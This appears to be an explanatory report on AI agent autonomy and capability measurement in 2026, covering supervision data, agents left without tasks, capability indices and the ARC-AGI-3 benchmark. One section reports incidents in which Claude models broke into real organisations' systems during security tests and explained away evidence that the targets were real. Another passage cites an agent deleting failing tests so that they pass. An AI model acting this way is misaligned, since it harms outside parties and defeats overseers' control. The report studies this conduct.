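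The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, along with better models. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Turn length is a crude measure, since a faster model can do the same job in less time. The figures also come from one company's product and are nearly a year old, and both models and harnesses have improved a great deal since then.

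Experience changes how people supervise the agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They have mostly stopped checking each step in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

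Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's employees reviewed the work later. All these figures describe how much agents were allowed to do on their own, but in nearly every case a person had still chosen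 the task.

### One goal, many sub-goals

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards another goal. If someone wants to hear a concert for its own sake, getting a ticket is an instrumental goal, and so is earning the money for it if they need to.

An AI agent with one assigned goal must set many instrumental goals, because an instruction usually describes a result but not how to reach it. In the earlier example of the login bug, the programmer asked only for a fix, and the agent chose each step. Nobody could have listed those steps in advance, since the result of one test determines what to look at next. A user who specified every step would also have done most of the work. Developers can't remove the ability to set instrumental goals without making the agent useless for long tasks.

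An agent's sub-goals can conflict with wishes the user never mentioned. For example, an agent asked to make all the tests pass could delete a failing test, which isn't what the programmer wanted. An agent can therefore cause trouble even when its final goal is ordinary.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that in philosophy, autonomy also includes deciding one's own goals. They use Zeigler's 1990 scale, on which a level 1 system achieves the objectives it is given, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They oppose building level 3 systems without responsible human oversight. The wording of level 3 is ambiguous, because a coding agent that adds "reproduce the error" to its plan has developed an objective in a weak sense. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale of "volition" that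 is clearer on this point, with a separate grade for systems that launch multi-step plans independently and the highest grade for those that sustain self-directed activity across different contexts.

If a system kept pursuing something nobody had asked for, across different tasks and even at the expense of its assigned work, that would be good evidence that it had a final goal of its own.

### What agents do without a task

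One way to look for such goals is to leave an agent without an assignment. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six leading models from four companies, running each three times. The instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly only replied. Each time an agent finished a response, the harness started it again with its earlier output, for ten cycles.

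The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 produced a variation on an ant-inspired algorithm that uses a "negative pheromone" to mark paths to avoid. It wrote a simulation it could not run, then found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on its own behaviour. For example, a Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the other seven, the agent took up philosophical questions, mostly about its own nature.

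The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophical, and Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Szeider attributes this to training and makes no claim that the models are conscious. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, but they had few ways to try with only a notebook and a message line. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which came close to telling it to keep busy.

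Two studies from late 2026 reached very different results. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent built from Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for thirty hours. Each had a virtual body, some blocks, a rock and a ring. The harness sent each agent the word "Begin" and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. The agents climbed hills, built towers, improvised bowling and tested the island's physics. One used the blocks to draw a different figure every hour for twenty-five hours in a row. Another cancelled its juggling record after working out that the catches had been too quick to be genuine, then tried again under stricter rules.

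The agents gained useful knowledge from the activity. When the researchers later set specific challenges, eight of the thirteen built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of thirteen newcomers. Six agents had discovered that a block goes much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know was possible. Some had also recorded false beliefs in their notes, which made them worse at particular challenges.

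These agents chose activities with no practical purpose, but a start-up file encouraged them by describing the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. As a check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file, but their main results come from the thirteen that had it. The agents also worked on the challenges when the researchers set them, so they evidently set aside their earlier pursuits when instructed.

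*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) found far less initiative in a more ordinary setting. The researchers gave ten models, most of them small or old by late 2026, the files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing up a budget. The files contained problems, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data. Across 1,800 runs, the researchers told the agent to do what it wanted, told it to explore and decide what to do, or said only that it had no assigned task.

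The agents read the records in 97% of these open-ended runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. In 80% they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. When told to write a short summary, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records they were summarising in only half. The harness gave them no way to ask the user a question, and in about a third of the open-ended runs their reasoning mentioned needing an instruction. The apparent lack of initiative was therefore sometimes a sensible response to having no task.

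In a further set of runs, Kozachek and Srivastava used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs, while the other nine models did so in about 3%. In 35% of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. In the island study, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on each measure of playful activity. Initiative seems to increase with capability, though the models also differ in their training.

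Groups of agents are harder to interpret. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed language-model agents with limited lifespans and no assigned objective in a simulated world with limited resources, and reported that they developed cooperative norms, divided labour and attempted to form governments. The agents had to find energy to survive, so the environment supplied much of their motivation.

These experiments show that models can generate goals when invited to. They are weak evidence that models have final goals that they keep across tasks, because none of the experiments tested whether an agent would pursue its chosen activity over an assigned task.

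### Did the models in the 2026 incidents have goals of their own?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment in September. Each exercise asked a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and stated that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked for between about 10 and 34 hours without a person involved, and attacked real systems in pursuit of the secret. (The assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given the model internet access.)

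Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased, as they tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to avoid oversight.

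On one reading, the models had no goals of their own, everything they did was a step towards solving the exercise, and the harm came from instrumental goals without proper limits. Some of their behaviour supports this. One model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that part of the test. Another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems only after it had been unable to abandon the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had correctly identified as real because it assumed the company was part of the test. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

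The other reading is that finishing the task had become something like a final goal, which the models pursued even against the wishes of the people who set it. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within the named systems. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had received, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. Stronger evidence that the internet was real also changed what the model wrote more than what it did. At one point, such evidence raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. The model gave up its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

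The first reading fits the evidence better. None of the models gave up progress on the exercise for some other purpose. A drive to finish whatever task it is given is unlikely to be a model's own goal, since what it aims at changes with each assignment. Anthropic attributes the fading of the reminders to momentum, in which the model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction. Momentum would make a model persist even if it had no lasting goal.

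There is reason for caution, however, because Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which had already misled it once. In July the company accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to conduct a separate investigation.

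The behaviour seems to respond to training. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

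## How evenly are current models' abilities spread?

The leading models of late 2026 have very uneven abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, tried ten times to load a washing machine by controlling a simulated robot, and the machine was empty at the end of every attempt, according to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this pattern, in which a model is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder.

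There are two main ways to measure breadth. One is to test a model on each ability in a list of human abilities. The other is to look for a pattern in scores on the benchmarks that AI researchers already use.

### A test battery from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their questions from tests for people. One general-knowledge question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Another asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened, to see whether the model invents an answer. A memory-storage question might ask the model to name somebody it "met" the day before. The battery describes kinds of task rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals.

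The table gives the 2025 results as a percentage of the marks available in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
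| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 made large gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but none in either kind of long-term memory. Its 40% for retrieval came entirely from producing ideas and words fluently, and it scored zero on avoiding made-up facts. Both models were quick with text but slow or unable to respond to images and sound, which kept their speed scores low.

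These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the battery's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models would probably do better in several domains. For instance, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require a similar ability.

### How much should one zero count?

The total depends on how the scorer combines the domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. An even stricter rule counts only the lowest score.

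| Rule | GPT-5 as published | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | A system with 1% for memory storage and 100% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 63% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 30% | 1% |

Almost all of the difference between GPT-5's arithmetic and geometric means comes from one domain, memory storage. Excluding that domain, the means would be 63% and 58% respectively.

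If the pass mark for AGI were 90%, the system in the last column would pass on the arithmetic mean and fail on the other two rules. Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at 100%, where all three rules agree, because each gives 100% only if every domain scores 100%. The choice of rule matters to anyone who sets a lower mark, or who takes GPT-5's 57% to mean it was more than halfway to AGI.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for averages that penalize low scores more than the arithmetic mean does, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, depends on working memory. Fourati's measure averages the results of a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to some that are even stricter than the geometric mean. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

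Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The formula replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, which keeps the mean above zero. That number is arbitrary but makes a big difference. If it were 0.1%, the mean would be about 31%, and if it were 1%, about 39%. Fourati supports the combined measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support, since a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard the setters made the puzzles.

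The best choice of average depends on the work. A system that remembers nothing from last week can still translate a letter perfectly, but a person who forgot every conversation overnight could hardly manage a building site, however good their mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile as well as the total.

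### One number from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, starts from existing benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, puts its size at about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. A simple average wouldn't work, because most models have taken only a minority of the tests, and a model that took only hard ones would look weak. The index therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, using the equation

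score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. If α is 2, the curve is steeper, and a model only one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

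Epoch knows only the scores, so it uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

Epoch AI's scale uses arbitrary units, like IQ. It puts the original GPT-4 at 126, GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September.

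A single number can summarise so many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. This pattern is evidence that the models' skills are connected. A model's index score can help predict how it will do on a similar benchmark it hasn't been tested on, which would be impossible if each skill developed separately.

A correlation between models' scores on different tests doesn't show that any of the models is general. In a school with pupils from five to fifteen, the older children are better at both spelling and the long jump. Age would predict both results fairly well, but a particular child could still be bad at one of them. Computing power may play a similar role among models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which models' abilities were closely related to the amount of computation used in their initial training. Newer models have also benefited from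 better methods, which could raise many scores together.

The common factor also covers only the abilities that the benchmarks test. If every model scored zero at a task that no benchmark includes, the index would be the same. A high position on the index doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

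### Is there a true scale of capability?

Lewis accepts that such measures put models in roughly the right order but denies that the gaps between them mean anything. On a thermometer, the step from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 40. The size of a step on the ECI, by contrast, depends on the S-shaped curve, under which a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch uses the conventional curve, but other curves can fit the data just as well and would give different gaps.

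Even with the perfect curve, the index would still measure only how likely a model is to answer benchmark questions correctly, and nobody knows how that translates into the ability people care about. If I get six answers right in a mathematics test and you get four, I am probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say that I am 50% better.

The objection matters most for claims about speed. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. Lewis suggests that some of the acceleration could come from the tests. Researchers introduced many new benchmarks around the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. These benchmarks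 also separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones, so steady progress could look like a sudden increase. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the acceleration could be partly real and partly an effect of the tests.

The objection doesn't change the order of models that are far apart. Epoch's 90% interval is 121 to 130 for the original GPT-4 and 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5, and no reasonable choice of curve would reverse their order. The order of models with close scores is less certain, because adding a few hard coding benchmarks would favour whichever model was best at coding.

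GPT-5's total score of 57% depends on the assumption that speed and reasoning each deserve a tenth of the marks, which nobody can verify. Results on particular tasks, such as GPT-5's failure on all the memory storage tasks, would be the same under any weighting.

### Mathematics and software engineering

The leading model differs by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate index scores for the two fields.

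| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170, a record | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

The three-point gap in software engineering is no wider than the margins of error Epoch gives for comparable overall scores, so it would be weak evidence by itself. However, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed a similar pattern in a separate test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

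The unevenness within a single model is easier to see when the tasks are less alike. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but very few people could solve those mathematics problems, while millions operate computers for a living.

### Why are abilities jagged?

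One proposed cause of the unevenness is the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models are strongest in knowledge, writing and mathematics, where there is a vast amount of material. Far less has been written about physical skills, such as how tightly to hold a wet plate, and writing isn't a good way to teach them.

Models' abilities are also uneven because some kinds of training work best where a computer can check the answers. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. This requires a quick and cheap way to recognise success. Software can check mathematical answers or run a program's tests millions of times without a person. But no automatic test reliably shows whether a legal strategy was wise or a business plan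 was sound, and human judges are slow and expensive, and often disagree.

Automatic checking would explain why models are so good at both mathematics and programming. It might also explain why a model could be better at mathematics than at programming, since code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. But then Claude Fable 5.1 should have fallen behind in software engineering too, and it leads there, so developers' priorities must also matter. Automatic checking alone isn't enough to produce a skill, because somebody also has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training. For example, models still fail to put clothes in a simulated washing machine, even though a computer can easily check whether the clothes are there.

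A third explanation is that models look uneven because people judge them by human abilities. Lewis argues that one factor summarises human abilities fairly well because human brains are alike, and another summarises language models' abilities because the models are alike, but the two factors don't match closely. Tasks that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for a model. Lewis suggests that a bat scientist would report that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". The gaps still matter, because employers designed most jobs around what people can do, and a system that lacks some ordinary human ability will keep running into tasks that need it.

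### Lasting memory and learning after training

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These normally stay fixed after the company releases the model. The model can use anything in its context window, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the session after it ends.

Developers have found ways to work around models' weak long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness and makes a system look more general than it is. Developers can put everything the model might need into a very long prompt, but this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and, in their view, fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They can also let the model search a collection of documents, which helps with facts but doesn't let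 it remember its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real solution might be to add a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the system works.

Agents in late 2026 often use written notes instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model chose which strategy notes to carry forward while it played unfamiliar games. The model recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. The robot test from Artificial Analysis also relied on notes. Each model practised a task five times in a row, and the testers kept only the files it had written, including any code. Each of the ten scored attempts then began with a fresh copy of those files, so a model couldn't use what it learned in one scored attempt in the next.

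Notes would be enough to answer many of the battery's storage questions, such as recalling a grocery list or an address from earlier in the day. An agent can also preserve a skill by saving a program that moves the robot's arm correctly and running it again. But the agent has to realise at the time what will be useful later, and it may write down something false, as some of the agents on the simulated islands did.

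How close a system appears to AGI depends partly on whether its notes count as memory. Burnell and colleagues advise testing the whole system, including its tools, which would mean counting them. If a tester gave GPT-5 30% for memory storage because of its notes, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

### Controlling a body

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery nor the DeepMind grid covers physical skill, but it matters under any definition of AGI based on paid work, because builders, nurses and cleaners all need it.

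Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models ran in the kind of harness used for coding agents. The test included ten household and light industrial tasks, with ten scored attempts at each, and the rooms, lighting and layout changed every time.

| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score out of 100, with partial credit |
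|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The results varied widely between tasks, even within this one test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of its 70 attempts (44%) at the other seven tasks. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

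Some of these failures may be due to the robot. A person handling wet plates with three stiff fingers, watching through a camera, would drop some too. How the model controls the robot also makes a large difference. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot.

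Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, used this division of labour with a real Unitree G1 robot. They connected GPT-6 Astra to a library of ready-made motor skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and to a store of images that recorded where things were. In a kitchen it hadn't seen before, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. When somebody asked for their medicine, which was out of view, the robot used the stored images to find it. The model needed no extra training for the kitchen, but it relied on the separate image store for memory and the skill library for movement.

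Progress has been fast. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. By the fifth iteration, the painting was remarkably good. This and the kitchen example are demonstrations, which show that a model can do something but not how reliably. The best evidence on reliability is still the simulated humanoid test, where the leading model failed 39 times in 100.

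## Can a model work out an unfamiliar task without instructions?

Unlike most tests of AI models, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives no instructions. The player, a person or a model, has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and what counts as winning, by trying things. The test therefore measures one kind of independence, the ability to start a task that nobody has explained. The best models scored below 1% in the spring and above 97% by the autumn, but people disagree about how much of that rise to credit to the models themselves.

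### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games' design. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make the games unlike existing video games. A player needs only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some of them pursue goals. Models get a short prompt that includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

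In a game called cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. The player starts by pressing keys to see what they do. One key turns the container and another applies the paint. The player then has to work out that the container's direction determines which side gets painted. No instructions explain the pattern, so the player must also guess that the aim is to copy it. After that, the player can plan when to turn the container and when to apply the paint. The foundation calls these four stages exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The game has six levels, and finishing one opens the next. The first level of every game is deliberately easy, while later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

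Models in the spring often explored successfully and then got stuck. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what the turning key did by its fourth action and had observed the paint key working by its sixth, but it never combined the two and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for one about sand or flooding. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes, and it never recovered. Completing one level is therefore weak evidence that a player understands the game.

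### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played games at a testing centre in San Francisco, though the technical paper gives the number as 486. Each earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. About ten people tried a typical game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had finished.

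The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, while only two of the fourteen who tried another did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the official scoring rule, so a model that scores 100% does much better than an ordinary person.

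The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and the model's score is

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth therefore scores 67%.

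Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience it needs, however much computation it uses. Counting moves also penalises blind guessing. To make luck less useful, the foundation accepted only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

### From under 1% to 100%

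The foundation tests commercial models on 55 private games. It now uses two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that each company built for its own models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No figure |
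| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | No figure | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 97.7% and 99.1% scores belong in the right-hand column because both are well above 81.2%, the leading score on the standard harness according to Faisal.

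Cheaper models remain far behind on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.8% on it, despite scoring 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of static puzzles. Being able to find a rule in finished examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can discover one by acting.

Smaller models do much better inside software designed for the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model to run on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours without internet access. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's annual competition. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together. Those choices were aimed at this benchmark, so the score is weaker evidence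 of how the model would handle other unfamiliar tasks.

### What each harness lets a model remember

Under the standard harness, a model keeps the notes it writes but loses its private reasoning after every move. The version that OpenAI examined in July also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the history gets too long, the adapter condenses the earlier part, as Codex does on long programming jobs.

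OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game from scratch at every move. With two memory features turned on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on a run that cost ARC Prize $26,098 and 99.9% on one that cost $18,817. The cheaper run still cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

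Preserved reasoning may not explain the whole gap. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little private reasoning to preserve. Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. This suggests how a harness handles the rest of the history also matters a great deal, although ARC Prize did not test the two features separately on Astra.

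### Which score measures the model?

In March, the foundation refused to include results from specially built harnesses in its official scores. It argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding", and that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. Its own trials supported this argument. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

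Later harnesses transferred more widely. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games with no change to their weights. The researchers reran the weaker games with Fable 5 and kept the higher score, which inflates the total. Even so, the models could do the necessary reasoning when software organised it for them, though it is less clear that they would have organised it themselves.

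The Provider Adapter gives much less help than that. It contains no strategy for the games, and developers can use the same memory features for any other work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, drew this distinction in a reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that comparisons are less equal when each company can use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

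The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes how people used the 99.9% score. Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in about two months. The article also argues that an assembled system earned the higher score, while OpenAI sells a model. This point is weaker, since the article notes that any developer can use the features in the adapter.

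The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do. The human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so erasing a model's reasoning makes the comparison with them less fair. The standard score is more useful for tracking progress, because the foundation has tested older models the same way. But it favours models that write good notes to themselves, so it isn't a neutral measure of ability. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about two with the adapter.

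### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was beating the median successful player. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models began finishing the games.

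Astra wrote its notes in shorthand. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms, which it identified by the numbers of their colours. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its character's position, that the character was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. The spring models had failed to condense what they saw accurately. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 formed a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations at all.

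In a separate trial, Astra could write and run code. It built new tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and store notes. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no tools, not even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

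### How far the result extends

ARC-AGI-3 gives good evidence that the best models can learn a small, unfamiliar system by experimenting with it and work out what success requires without being told. In the spring, they could hardly do this under the test's conditions.

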